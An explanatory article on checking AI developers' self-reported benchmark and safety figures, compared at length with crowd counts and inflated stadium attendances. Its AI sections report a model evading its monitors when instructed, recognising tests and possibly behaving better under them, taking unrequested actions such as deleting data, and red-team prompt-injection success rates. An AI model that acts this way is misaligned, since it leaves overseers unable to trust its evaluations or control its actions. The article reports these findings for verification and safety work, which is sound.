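# Independent verification of the capability and safety figures AI developers report about themselves

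## What do AI developers report about themselves, and what does it take to check it?

When AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release a model, they also publish figures about it, including the share of programming tasks it completed, the share of attacks its protections stopped, and how often it did something its user had not allowed. In many cases the developer ran the tests itself. Independent verification means that people outside the company check whether these figures are true and whether they mean what readers take them to mean.

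The problem of checking self-reported figures is older than AI. Organisers of marches estimate their own crowds and sports clubs announce their own attendances, and people have worked out ways to catch inflated numbers. AI figures are harder to check in one respect, because what is being measured usually sits on the company's own computers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced developers, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether a company's safety promises hold. People choosing an AI system typically combine the company's own assessments with those of outsiders. The company's staff have a stake in the result, and outsiders who may have no stake often lack the access that staff have.

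### The kinds of figure

Capability scores are the most familiar figures that developers report. A developer runs its model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publishes the percentage in a launch post or on a product page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026. The first result in its table is 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, compared with 32.4% for the model's predecessor.

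Dangerous-capability results look the same but concern skills that could do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports a 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI lists the score near the top of the post among the model's achievements, and again further down as part of the case for stronger safeguards.

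Safeguard success rates measure how well protections hold. They usually appear in the system card, the document in which a developer reports test results when it releases a model. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

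The same card also reports a misbehaviour rate. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, had the new model continue each one in a simulated workspace, and used an automated monitor to grade misconduct from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above, or in 0.063% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

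Incident counts concern real events, and they depend heavily on who was looking. OpenAI reports no genuine cases of grade 4, which it reserves for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The grade has come up only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, so the monitor could have missed genuine cases.

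The last type of reported result is a rating, which summarizes many results in a word. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated that model, Astra's successor, "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" both for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. These ratings describe what the model can do before accounting for safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters. Developers assess the remaining danger in a risk report, a written argument about how much danger their models pose. That assessment may also be a single word, such as "low". Because a reviewer can't rerun a one-word rating, they have to examine the argument behind it.

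### One score taken apart

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer. Producing that score involved at least six choices.

Checking a reported score requires knowing which version of the model was tested. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and notes that the ChatGPT product may behave slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ. It also requires knowing the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model during a test. The harness can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

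Scores also depend on the token budget, the amount of text the model may generate while working on a task. Users set it indirectly by choosing an "effort" level. OpenAI publishes the highest score from any effort level, so a customer on a cheaper setting should expect lower scores. The number of attempts allowed also matters, and the table doesn't give it for OSWorld. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

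The 72.6% also covers only the tasks that work without internet access. It is a "partial score", which gives credit for partly completed tasks, whereas a stricter rule would count only finished ones.

A benchmark's name doesn't fully specify what was tested. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on the offline, partially scored set of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test. The two scores are seven points apart, yet both may be right, and a news story could call either one "Astra's OSWorld score".

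Some scoring rules are simple enough for readers to check the calculation. HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, rewards long answers, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's raw score was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters. That is 1,185 characters over the threshold, so the penalty is about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. This confirms OpenAI's arithmetic but doesn't verify the raw score.

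OpenAI disclosed most of these choices in labels and footnotes, but people who read only a headline or a bar chart will not see them, and many reports have disclosed less. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, from developers and outside bodies, on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.15 for method but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources. The grades measure disclosure, so a low grade does not mean that the tests were bad.

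### Four checks

Checking a reported figure involves four questions, each requiring different evidence: which system produced it (identity), whether rerunning the test gives the same figure (repeatability), whether the figure supports the claim (validity), and what the developer left out (completeness).

One score in the comparison column of the GPT-6 Astra launch post came from a different system than the one named. OpenAI listed 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, another test of software attacks, and explained in a footnote that the score came from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Customers who buy Fable do not get Mythos. The score may be a fair estimate of what the underlying model can do, but for anyone deciding what to buy, it is listed under the wrong name.

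HealthBench Professional also illustrates repeatability. Astra's score is 63.4% in the launch post but 64.7% in the system card, because OpenAI found a misconfiguration and revised its HealthBench values nearly three weeks after release. The correction raised the score, so the error looks like an honest mistake. HealthBench is public, so an outsider with ordinary access to the model could have caught the error by running the test.

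Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has a validity problem, because the flaws in the benchmark were already known and the model may have seen them in training. This is a form of contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data or that a model can find them during the test. OpenAI raised this concern itself and built a second test from 20 serious flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, and some may not allow the required attack at all under the test's rules, which would put 100% out of reach. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. The second test's results still support the claim that Astra is far better at this work than its predecessor, but not the claim that it can exploit practically any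 known flaw.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to check from outside, because outsiders can't tell that a result is missing unless someone, such as a competitor, mentions it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and noted that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. The fallback is a less capable model that answers when Fable's safeguards flag a request.

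The nine excluded tasks make Fable's full score uncertain by nine divided by the number of tasks in the exam. Suppose, for illustration, that the exam had 150 tasks and Fable scored 50% on the other 141. Its full score would be 47% if it had failed all nine and 53% if it had passed them all, a difference of six points, which is more than the lead in dispute. There is a reasonable argument for excluding the nine tasks, because another model did some of the work. But Fable's customers get that fallback model too, so a score for Fable alone leaves out part of what they use.

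### Sampling error

Even a figure that passes all four checks depends partly on luck, because a benchmark is a sample of possible questions and another sample would have given a slightly different score.

Take a model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. Each question counts as 1 or 0, and a result of that kind with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck:

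√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

About 95% of the time, a measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, which is 3.5 points for a score of 80% on 500 questions. A reported 80% therefore means roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. When two models answer different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times larger, and the margin grows to about 5 points. The margin is usually narrower when both models answer the same questions, because an easy set raises both scores.

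Published tables often rank models on very small differences in score. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 53.5%. The three models are effectively tied, because measuring even one of these scores to within 0.2 points, the gap between the highest and lowest, would take roughly 240,000 pass-or-fail tasks.

Scores on small test sets are even more uncertain. A score of 39.0% on a test of 20 flaws could have a standard error as high as 11 points. Since 39% of 20 is not a whole number, OpenAI presumably averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty that comes from which 20 flaws were included in the test.

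Publishing the highest score across effort settings also biases the reported score upward. If six settings were equally good, each with an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the highest of the six scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the settings are tested on the same questions.

For rare events, the margin of error is roughly twice the square root of the count. This gives a range of 22 to 46 for Astra's 34 serious flags and 56 to 90 for GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. The ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. A count of zero also has a margin. If an event has probability p, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. OpenAI reports in the system card that Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests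 its systems or reviews its claims), saw Astra falsify no data labels in 20,000 runs of a control test. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%.

More runs would have narrowed the margin of error, but they would not have shown whether the tests were valid. Apollo also found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For this reason, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

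### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between several terms for checking AI systems that people often use interchangeably. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations behind them, though developers mostly use the word for tests of the systems alone. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated evaluation result or the amount of computing power used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both, and a self-assessment is one that a developer carries out on itself.

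By these definitions, OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks is an evaluation within a self-assessment. Gray Swan and Apollo carried out third-party evaluations and produced new numbers, which OpenAI published in its system card. Those evaluations did not verify the 34 flags. To verify them, an outsider would need the tasks, the model's responses and the monitor's verdicts, and would have to read a sample of the unflagged cases for any problems the monitor missed.

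An audit is broader than any of these. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For advanced AI, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor could ask whether OpenAI had run other simulations that came out worse, which rerunning the published test would not reveal. Brundage and colleagues expect the core difficulty of the most demanding audits to be this kind of check, confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process.

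## How is a disputed crowd size checked?

A crowd figure is easier to check than an AI company's figures, because anyone could photograph the crowd in public, while an auditor of an AI company needs access that only the company can grant. Since the 1960s, reporters, statisticians and police forces have used photographs to test claims about the size of rallies and marches, and have often found that the organisers' figure was at least double their own.

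### The density grid

The usual method comes from Herbert Jacobs, a journalist who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s. Police estimated the crowd at one student protest there at 7,000 to 10,000, and newspapers printed the figure. Time magazine reported that Jacobs bought an enlarged aerial photograph, ruled it into one-inch squares and spent four hours counting heads through a magnifying glass, reaching a total of 2,804.

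To avoid counting every head, Jacobs used the plaza's paving, which formed 22-foot squares. At later rallies, Jacobs counted the students in several squares to find how much space each person took up. The general method is to divide the occupied ground into zones, estimate the number of people per square metre in each, multiply by the zone's area and add the results. *How many were there when it mattered?* (Watson and Yip, 2011) gives Jacobs's rule of thumb as about one person per square metre in a loose crowd, two in a solid crowd and four in a very dense one. *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, calls the last of these "mosh pit density", at which nobody can move without touching someone else.

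Take a rally that fills three zones, with the densest nearest the stage:

| Zone | Area (m²) | People per m² | People | People if the whole area were as dense as the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Back | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | | 70,000 | 160,000 |

A counter who measured the density at the front and applied it to the whole crowd would report more than twice the true number, even with the correct area.

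A biased counter would inflate the density estimate. Area is easy to check, because anyone can measure a square on a map and photographs show where the crowd stopped. Density varies across a crowd and is hard to judge by eye, especially from a stage, where the nearest people are also the most tightly packed. Footage shot from a distance also makes a crowd look denser than it is. In the example, overstating every area by 10% adds 7,000 people, while mistaking the loose crowd at the back for a solid one adds 20,000.

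Honest counters make errors too. If the estimates of area and density have independent errors, with relative standard errors a and d, the relative standard error of the total is √(a² + d²), so 5% and 10% combine to about 11%. Watson and Yip consider an error of about 10% achievable even with a moderately good photograph. Estimates for the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton ranged from 500,000 to a million, and they calculate that two such figures would need an error of about 20% to be compatible. Honest error can therefore just about explain a twofold gap, but a much larger one suggests that somebody is exaggerating or that the two sides are counting different things.

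The same arithmetic can test a claimed total by showing the density it would require. At a 2011 vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park, organisers claimed 150,000 people and police estimated 77,000. The BBC and Reuters used the organisers' figure. The site covered 42,000 square metres, so a crowd of 150,000 would have meant almost four people per square metre throughout. Watson and Yip judged the actual density to be slightly under two, which supports the police estimate.

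Full Fact reports a more extreme case from London, where the organiser of the "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 claimed that three million people attended. Milad Haghani, a crowd researcher at the University of Melbourne, measured the main road the marchers used, rounded its dimensions up and doubled the result to be generous, which gave 28,000 square metres. Three million people in that space would mean more than 100 per square metre. The density in the 1989 Hillsborough stadium crush, which killed 97 people, reached 10 per square metre. Haghani estimated the crowd at 60,000 to 90,000. This calculation limits only how many people could be there at once. But even with 150,000 people at a time, which Full Fact treats as the maximum, the road would have had to fill and empty twenty times to reach three million.

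### Crowds that move

Turnover matters more in an ordinary march. If 50,000 people are present at any moment and newcomers replace half of them, 75,000 have taken part, but no photograph will show more than 50,000. A march may also have an orderly head and a straggling tail, which makes its area and density hard to measure.

Observers can instead count the people who pass a point on the route, usually by sampling, such as counting for one minute in every five. This misses anyone who left before that point or joined after it. To correct for this, they can telephone a sample of the public afterwards, find people who marched and ask whether they passed the point. If 60,000 people passed it and 80% of the marchers in the survey say they passed it, the estimate is 60,000 / 0.8 = 75,000. But most people who answer the phone will not have marched, and those who did may be afraid to tell a stranger.

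Watson and Yip prefer two counting points, A near the start and B near the end, with a survey on the spot. Interviewers at B ask a sample of marchers whether they joined before A. If q is the share who did, the estimated total is

N = N_A + (1 − q) × N_B

where N_A and N_B are the counts at the two points. The formula takes everyone who passed A and adds only those at B who had not passed A already. It still misses people who joined and left between the points, as well as those who left before A or joined after B.

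Chow, Yip and Wong (2023), in *An integrated framework of mobile crowd estimation*, used this method on the Hong Kong march of 1 July 2019. The organisers claimed 550,000 people and the police 190,000. At each point, volunteers counted by eye while software on tablet computers counted people in live video, and the researchers averaged the two. They arrived at 200,762 people at A and 239,648 at B, and 68.2% of the 500 marchers they surveyed at B had passed A:

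200,762 + 0.318 × 239,648 ≈ 276,970

They gave a 95% confidence interval of 263,663 to 290,276. Their estimate is about half the organisers' figure and well above the police figure, but the police estimated only the crowd at its peak. Two other outside counts gave similar results. The Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute estimated 265,000. Reuters estimated about 220,000, but it counted from a single point late in the route and missed people who had already left.

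The confidence interval is too narrow, however, because it allows for sampling error but not for disagreement between the volunteers' and the software's counts. The two agreed to within about 2% at A, but at B the software's final count was about 50% higher. The volunteers at B had stopped early because of a misunderstanding, and the software became unreliable after sunset, so the researchers filled in the missing hours of both counts with fitted curves. The volunteers' counts alone give a total of 263,368, and the software's alone give 290,571. Both totals fall just outside the published interval, though they are still far below 550,000. Readers can calculate these totals themselves because Chow and colleagues published all the inputs.

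### The Million Man March

On 16 October 1995, Black men from across the United States gathered on the National Mall in Washington for the Million Man March. The Nation of Islam, which organised the march, put the crowd at 1.5 to 2 million. The National Park Service estimated 400,000. Louis Farrakhan, the Nation of Islam's leader, accused the Park Service of racism and threatened to sue.

The television network ABC commissioned a third estimate from Boston University's Center for Remote Sensing. *Remote Sensing, Controversy and the Million Man March*, by the center's director, El-Baz, describes two counts. The first used scans of ten Park Police photographs and gave 878,587, with a 25% margin of error. The Park Service then offered its original negatives for a recount. The team matched twelve photographs, all taken at a slant, to an overhead map of the Mall, using about 40 fixed points in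 each, such as road junctions and the corners of buildings. They tagged each person they could make out and assigned crowd densities elsewhere. The second count gave 837,214 with a 20% margin of error, or roughly 670,000 to 1,005,000. That range excludes both sides' figures, although a million is just inside it.

The Park Police explained their method at a meeting with the Boston team. They used photographs taken from a helicopter, along with the number of parked buses and extra Metro passengers. The photographs had obvious gaps. The helicopter could not fly directly over the crowd, so trees and museum buildings hid large areas, and the crew took no pictures between 11:30 a.m. and 3 p.m., while the organisers put the peak at about 1 p.m. After the meeting, the Park Service signed a statement that its figure could "no longer be considered final". Its director, Roger Kennedy, had already conceded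 to Janofsky, a New York Times reporter, that the crowd was larger than 450,000 and might have been 600,000, according to *How Many Men Were There In The Million Man March?*.

The Boston count also had a weak input. It assumed six people per square metre in the densest areas because El-Baz had drawn a square metre on the laboratory floor and seen how many people could easily fit. This test didn't measure how tightly people stood on the Mall for hours. The Park Police allowed three to five square feet per person, or roughly two to three and a half people per square metre. If the densest areas really held four people per square metre, and the Boston team had overstated every other density in the same proportion, its count would fall to about 558,000. That is well below the bottom of its stated range and within the range Kennedy gave. Watson and Yip note that the Park Service never retracted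 its estimate and that other statisticians have supported it. The evidence leaves the true figure uncertain by a factor of about two, but it gives little support to a claim of 1.5 million or more.

Farrakhan never filed the lawsuit, according to PBS, but the dispute helped end the official counts. Kennedy had told Janofsky that organisers complained about the Park Service's figures every time. In June 1996 the House Appropriations Committee provided no money for crowd counting on federal property in Washington and wrote that organisers who wanted an estimate should "hire a private sector firm". The Park Service's method had been poor, but its figures did not measure its own success. Under the new arrangement, organisers chose who counted their crowds.

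### The 2017 inauguration

There was therefore no official count when Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017. The next day Trump said that the crowd had looked like a million and a half people and had stretched back to the Washington Monument. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, used a basic density grid, dividing the Mall into three sections that held 250,000, 220,000 and 250,000 people and saying that all of them had been full. That adds up to 720,000, less than half of Trump's figure.

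Because Spicer had named the sections, others could check them. *The Facts on Crowd Size* (2017), from the website FactCheck.org, cites a Reuters photograph taken from the top of the monument at 12:01 p.m., about a minute after the oath, that shows the crowd stopping well short of the monument. Spicer had also said that 420,000 people used the Metro that day, compared with 317,000 at Barack Obama's second inauguration in 2013. The 2013 figure was real but covered only the hours up to 11 a.m. The transit authority counted 193,000 over the same hours in 2017. Its full-day counts were 570,557 in 2017 and 782,000 in 2013. Spicer later acknowledged that the authority's numbers were different and said the inaugural committee had supplied his.

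Marcel Altenburg and Keith Still, crowd scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University, estimated the crowds at Trump's inauguration and the Women's March for the New York Times. Slate's *Women's March on Washington Was Three Times Larger Than Inauguration* (2017) reports their estimates as about 160,000 people shortly before Trump spoke and at least 470,000 in the same area during the march the next afternoon. Still's *Inaguration Crowds* says they used seven live video feeds, some of them low-resolution, together with car park and Metro data.

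The figure of 160,000 is far from certain, because cloud prevented useful satellite pictures. Steve Doig, a journalism professor at Arizona State University, had used a satellite image to estimate Obama's 2009 crowd at 800,000, and he judged from photographs that it was about three times the size of Trump's, which would put Trump's at about 270,000. But the dispute was about whether Trump's crowd was the largest ever, and two photographs from the same spot were enough to settle that, even without a reliable total for either crowd.

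Two days after his first statement, Spicer changed the claim, saying the record was for the total audience, including people who had watched on television or online. FactCheck.org found that this might be true, but that nobody had the data to prove or disprove it.

### A shared count in Paris

Disputes over French marches involve even larger gaps. ANSA's *Parigi guerra di cifre sul corteo fra 500 000 e 55 000* (2023) reports three figures for a march in Paris on 31 January 2023: 500,000 from the CGT trade union, 87,000 from the police and 55,000 from Occurrence, a research firm that counts marches for a group of French media organisations.

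The Paris police use a counting procedure that favours higher figures, though organisers often accuse them of undercounting. In *Compter le nombre de manifestants sur la voie publique*, Muller (2015), a retired official of the national statistics institute, describes the procedure, which he reviewed as a member of a three-person commission. Two teams count separately from raised positions. The police take the higher count and add about 10% for people the teams may have missed, and a different team recounts from video two days later. The commission also recounted several marches from video and got totals of the same order. It met two of the unions and found that they no longer had a real counting method, since they thought they knew in advance how many people they had mobilised. The police chief had chosen the commission's members, though Muller says that their independence was respected.

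The firm Occurrence places a sensor in a window above the route, often in a hotel room, and counts everyone who crosses a line on the boulevard, including bystanders and plain-clothes police. *Compter les manifestants* (Adary, Didier and Previeux, 2021), an interview with the firm's founder, describes two checks of the sensor. In the first, staff and journalists filmed a whole march and recounted it by hand, frame by frame, which took about eight hours for a two-and-a-half-hour march. They found a 3% margin of error. The firm also tested the sensor on marathons, where runners' numbered bibs provide a nearly exact count for comparison.

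A hostile article on the communist website Initiative communiste, *Comptage des manifestants par « occurence »*, questions the firm's independence and points out that the firm advertises how close its figures usually are to those of the police. The figures could equally be close because both are roughly right, and the hand recount is better evidence than any promise of neutrality.

A more serious weakness is that Occurrence now usually counts at only one point. Adary says this is partly to avoid ending up with two counts that disagree, but such a disagreement would be informative. The 3% margin also covers only people who cross the counting line. Even so, the CGT's figure could be right only if almost nine in ten of the marchers in January 2023 missed the line.

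### From crowds to test scores

In all of these disputes, outsiders could see the crowd or pictures of it. They could also find out how at least one side had reached its figure and question the inputs one at a time. For example, they could challenge Boston University's figure of six people per square metre without first deciding whether the university was trustworthy.

Outsiders can sometimes check an AI test score as directly as a crowd size. When a model is on sale and the benchmark is public, as with HealthBench Professional, they can run the test themselves and repeat it later, whereas a march happens only once. But they cannot rerun a test on an unreleased model, or OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks from its own staff's work. Counting a crowd does not change its size, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

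AI developers also often publish some of their method, but their inputs are harder to dispute. A crowd total is calculated from an area that anyone can measure and a density limited by how closely people can stand, so a claim of three million can be refuted without a rival count. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is calculated from its results on separate tasks. Readers cannot recompute the score unless OpenAI publishes those results, and no physical limit would expose an inflated one. Outsiders can make rough physical estimates of the computing power used to train a model, but those estimates do not show how well it did on a test.

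Watson and Yip recommend that anyone who publishes a crowd estimate based on area and density also publish both values. For a test score, the equivalent would be the model version, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and the graded answer to each question. With these, a reader could recalculate the score and look for answers the developer marked too generously.

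## Why do announced stadium attendances exceed the gate count?

Almost everyone at a stadium comes in through an entrance, so the club can keep a gate count, the number of people or tickets recorded there. Many American teams announce a larger number. When North Carolina State University's football team played Notre Dame during a hurricane in October 2016, the university reported an attendance of 58,200. That was the number of tickets it had distributed, according to the magazine Business North Carolina. Scanners at the gates had read 24,659 tickets.

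### Four counts of one game

Suppose a stadium sells 30,000 tickets for a game and gives away another 6,000 to sponsors, schools and players' families. It rains, and the scanners read only 20,000 tickets. Staff at one crowded gate tear 500 more by hand instead of scanning them. Another 1,500 people get in without tickets, including ushers, food sellers, reporters and a marching band.

| Count | Total | What it is useful for |
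|---|---|---|
| Tickets sold | 30,000 | Working out ticket income |
| Tickets distributed, including free ones | 36,000 | Knowing how many ticket holders could have come |
| Tickets scanned | 20,000 | Estimating how many ticket holders did come |
| People present | 22,000 | Planning an evacuation |

All four totals are true, but announcing an attendance of 36,000 can mislead because most people take "attendance" to mean the number who attended. An advertiser who pays by the head using that figure pays for 14,000 people who never saw the advertisement. Which of the people present should be counted also depends on the purpose. A fire officer needs all 22,000, but someone measuring the team's popularity would leave out the 1,500 who were there to work or perform.

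The counts can also change separately. If the stadium gives away 5,000 more tickets and nobody uses them, the distributed total rises to 41,000 but the crowd stays the same size. If 5,000 season-ticket holders stop coming, scans fall by a quarter, but the totals for tickets sold and distributed don't change until those people decline to renew.

Capital News Service's *NCAA rules help UMD, others inflate football attendance figures* (2019) gives three counts for Maryland's game against Illinois in October 2018. The University of Maryland announced 30,387 people, having sold just over 24,000 tickets and scanned fewer than 11,000. Matt Monroe, who ran its ticket operations, called announcing distributed tickets "common practice" and said a paid ticket belongs in the total because it brings in revenue. Revenue is a good reason to report ticket sales, but not to call them attendance. Average scans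 fell between 2017 and 2018 at all nine universities in Maryland's league whose records Capital News Service obtained.

### Baseball's change of definition

Teams in the National League, one of baseball's two major leagues, announced the gate count through 1992, according to Major League Baseball spokesman Rich Levin in the Los Angeles Times' *Attendance figures that count tickets sold, not turnstile clicks* (2005). The official figure has since become tickets sold, and Levin gave revenue sharing as the reason. In 2005 each team paid 34% of its revenue, including most ticket income, into a pool for the teams that earned least. A sold ticket brings in the same money whether or not anyone uses it, so tickets sold is a sensible count for dividing income. But Levin was describing the 2005 rules, more than a decade after the change, so his explanation may account better for why baseball kept the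 definition than for why it adopted it.

The switch from the gate count to tickets sold makes attendance figures from before and after 1992 hard to compare. If a share r of the tickets sold goes unused, the switch multiplies the reported figure by 1/(1 − r). An executive at one National League team put the average no-show rate at 18% to 20%. At those rates, the switch raises reported attendance by 22% to 25% for the same number of spectators.

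The Los Angeles Angels used both the announced attendance and the gate count. For a Tuesday afternoon game in April 2005, they announced 38,667 people, but 40% of the ticket holders did not come, leaving about 23,000. The team knew the absences had cost it about $250,000 in food, merchandise and parking sales. Yet it pitched the stadium to advertisers on announced attendance of more than three million a year, and some sponsors paid a bonus if attendance passed a set level. The Angels gave a newspaper their no-show rates, but the Dodgers declined to share theirs.

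The Los Angeles Times stopped routinely printing attendance figures. Its sports editor, Bill Dwyre, wrote that the paper had been "intentionally presenting inaccurate information while attributing it to the home team". Leagues can report a gate count. Number Tamer, which compiles baseball attendance figures, notes that the small Pecos League leaves out no-shows, while major league totals include them.

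### The 2018 scan comparison

Many college football teams belong to public universities, so outsiders can use public-records laws to obtain their documents even when the teams decline to answer questions. Rachel Bachman, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, used those laws to request scan counts. The University of Oregon (2018) has published the request it received from her on 24 May 2018. For each home game of the 2017 season, she asked for the number of tickets scanned or counted, the number given away, and the number bought by the university or its agents. Oregon supplied records on 19 June.

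Bachman published the comparison at the end of August, with figures from 96 universities. Scans averaged about 71% of announced attendance. Oregon announced 388,000 people over the season and scanned 304,450 tickets, or 78% (Jaquiss, *Oregon's Big Football Programs Part of National Trend of Overstating Attendance*, 2018). Smaller programmes tended to have wider gaps. Louisiana-Monroe announced 49,640 over the season and scanned 13,302, about 27%, which was not the worst ratio in the data (FootballScoop, *College football's attendance crisis is worse than you think it is*, 2025). Only four schools scanned more than 90% of what they announced, including the Naval Academy, which used its scan count as its announced attendance.

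Well-known teams had large gaps too. Scanned tickets came to 57% of announced attendance at Florida State and 58% at Arkansas, according to Sports Business Daily (2018). For the last game of Arkansas's season, WholeHogSports' *Announced crowds for Hogs scrutinized* lists an announced crowd of 64,529, with 60,700 tickets distributed and 29,470 used. The announced crowd exceeded the number of tickets distributed by 3,829, which free and unused tickets cannot explain. The university said it also counted police officers, student athletes, journalists and people working at the game, and that its practice was "consistent with many universities around the nation".

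Other schools disputed the scanner counts. Arkansas State, which scanned 38% of its announced attendance, called its count "unreliable" because scanners had malfunctioned at two games and students got in free without tickets. Leaving out the two games raises the ratio only to 42%. The uncounted students are a fair objection, but the records don't show how many there were.

The University of Michigan claimed an unbroken run of crowds above 100,000 since 1975, although scanners had read fewer than 80,000 tickets at two games in 2017. Its spokesman Dave Ablauf told the Ann Arbor Observer's *Who's Counting* that staff could not scan every ticket in the rush before kick-off. Michigan also counted bands, journalists and stadium workers. A crowd of 100,000 at either game would have required more than 20,000 people with unscanned tickets or no ticket.

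Gate counts therefore miss some people, much as a single counting point on a march does, and the size of the error varies from place to place. A newer comparison has the same weakness. In *The fans who went missing*, Chick analysed the 2025 season using records that the journalist David Covucci had obtained from 55 public universities. Over 353 games, the universities announced a total attendance of 15.4 million and scanned 11.0 million tickets, again about 71%. Several schools warned that they often don't scan student tickets, whereas Utah State added unscanned student tickets to its scan totals. Missed students would explain the whole gap only if they numbered in the millions.

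The choice of count also affects research. Popp, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Predicting Ticket Holder No-Shows* that nearly all studies of demand for live sport use reported attendance. The paper compares reported attendance with the gate count, using the scan records given to the Wall Street Journal.

### The 15,000 rule

Some universities needed a high attendance figure to stay in the top division. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, required members of its Football Bowl Subdivision to average 15,000 people at home games. When the threshold first applied, in 2004, only people who actually attended counted. The NCAA's board loosened it a year later, according to Brown (2005) in *Presidents adjust Division I-A football attendance standard*. Some members thought universities couldn't control actual attendance, since bad weather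 could keep people away, so the board let schools qualify with 15,000 in paid attendance in one season out of two.

The NCAA's *Division I Proposal* (2023) contains the full text of the later rule. A ticket counted as paid if it sold for at least a third of the highest regular price, "regardless of whether they are used for admission". Apart from tickets obtained through an opposing school, the text put no limit on who could buy them. A school that fell short could therefore buy its own tickets, at a cost of

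C = S × p/3

where S is the number of tickets missing and p is the highest regular price.

Northern Illinois University bought tickets to its own home games in 2017. It had six that season, so it needed 90,000 paid tickets to meet the NCAA's requirement. Krause reports in *NIU ticket office buys back 56,345 tickets* that the university bought 38,320 at $6.67, a third of $20, for about $255,600. It bought another 18,025 at $1, too low a price for them to count. The university announced a total attendance of 67,748 for the season, which was below the 90,000 it needed but above the 44,084 tickets and student cards it scanned.

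Because the cost depends on the ticket price, the rule gave struggling teams a reason to keep prices low. Eastern Michigan University charged $9 and sold its sponsor Pepsi 50,000 tickets at $3 each in 2010. At Northern Illinois's price, the same number would have cost more than twice as much. Woodhouse (2011), in *Eastern Michigan University struggles to increase football attendance*, lists the university's average attendance in NCAA reports, which rose every time Pepsi bought tickets:

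| Year without a Pepsi purchase | Average | Year with a Pepsi purchase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5,219 | 2006 | 14,734 |
| 2007 | 7,448 | 2008 | 18,951 |
| 2009 | 5,016 | 2010 | 15,885 |

The university's own estimate for 2010 was about 6,400 people a game.

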